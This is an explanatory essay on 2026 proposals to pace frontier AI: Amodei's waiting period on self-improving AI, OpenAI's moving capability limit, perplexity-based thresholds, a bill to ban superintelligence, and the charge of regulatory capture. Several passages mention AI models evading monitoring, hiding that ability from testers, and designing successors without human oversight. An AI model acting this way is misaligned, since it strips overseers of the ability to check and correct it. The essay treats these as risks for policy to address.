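*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed this in November with an outline for legislation. Amodei thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. His five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

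Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises what these would involve. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The government or licensed outside testers could block a company from training a model as well as from releasing it. The power to block training matters because a model can be dangerous inside the company before any customer uses it. Under the last principle, a company could not train or deploy a model past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

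The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei's worry is that AI could design its own successors with no human oversight. A wait has little effect while development is slow and a large one when it is fast. Say the wait is 75 days and adds its full length to the time between models:

> Models 300 days apart: 300 + 75 = 375 days, or 25% longer
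>
> Models 30 days apart: 30 + 75 = 105 days, or 250% longer

The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could carry on with the older model in the meantime.

Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. This applies differential development to a single system, since the wait delays only some uses of the model. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), Amodei said the 14-day wait could get longer over time.

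Some critics find this far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He wants the car to stop. Häggström supposes that it would take six more generations of models to get from self-improving AI to his danger point. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six of the legal waits would add 12 to 18 months.

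Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with several of Amodei's principles but objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can make the risks very small. Whether it can matters more than how many days a delay lasts. If researchers know how to make AI safe and only need time, each week of waiting is useful. But if nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, a fixed wait may end with the problem unsolved, and only a limit that lasts until it is solved would help.

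### Altman and Brockman's moving limit

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, see the gap between AI and people as a problem in itself. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their explanation that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On this view, a limit could be necessary even if safety research succeeded in making AI do what its developers intended.

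OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that nobody pass a threshold without showing that the safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The paper gives human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Its standard of value therefore includes self-government as well as welfare, as Elmore and De Simone's does, although they want very different policies.

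Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a limit that can rise may still hold for years. But until the companies agree on what evidence would keep it from rising, nobody can tell how much it would restrain them.

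### Perplexity as the yardstick

To measure how close a model is to a limit, Pachocki suggested perplexity, a score of how well it predicts text. For each word in a test passage, the model assigns a probability p to the word that actually comes next. (Models really work with pieces of words.) The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is calculated from it:

> Perplexity = e^loss

If the model always gives the correct word a probability of 1/8, its loss is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model has lower loss and perplexity.

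Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's figures and published similar ones for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. But he identified three drawbacks to using the score as a limit. One is that the score describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Perplexity does not measure what the model gains from the reinforcement learning that follows, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

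According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports a worry that companies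 could use the time to find better training methods.

Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two make the limit more selective. A limit on perplexity holds back everything a better predictor can do, including medical research, whereas a limit on evading monitoring restricts an ability few honest users need. But a limit on evasion works only if testers can detect that ability in a model that may be good at hiding it.

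### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar treat superintelligence itself as the problem. In September 2026, they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. According to the Reason magazine article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for it.

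A ban avoids the question of how much safety research is enough, but its effect depends heavily on how it defines the forbidden system. A short list of precursors may let companies come close to superintelligence without breaking the law, while a long one covers useful systems that already exist, which is Reason's objection. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would forbid the process that Amodei's waiting period would delay. This ban is the more selective of the two because it would leave companies free to improve medical software in other ways.

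### Who does the choosing?

Any policy of favouring some advances gives somebody the power to choose them, and that person may have their own interests. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. Karpf, a critic of unregulated AI companies, raised a similar doubt in September. He noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and argued that the industry should not police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

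Whether the plan would protect Anthropic depends on the rule. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of a rival. If both must stop at the same threshold until safety catches up, Anthropic gets there first and the rival closes the gap while Anthropic waits. If both must wait 75 days after each new model, Anthropic keeps roughly the same lead. If both must pay for the same expensive tests, the poorer company is hurt more. Amodei's plan contains all three kinds of rule, so Sacks's charge fits some parts better than others.

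Two other details count against the charge. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would probably ask for a mild federal law that overrides stricter state laws. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and as saying that obeying it should not protect AI companies from being sued for harm. But Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China, which would hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors whatever his reasons. Legislators can judge each rule without settling his motives by asking which companies it would delay and by how much, and they can have the thresholds set by people who own no shares in any of those companies.
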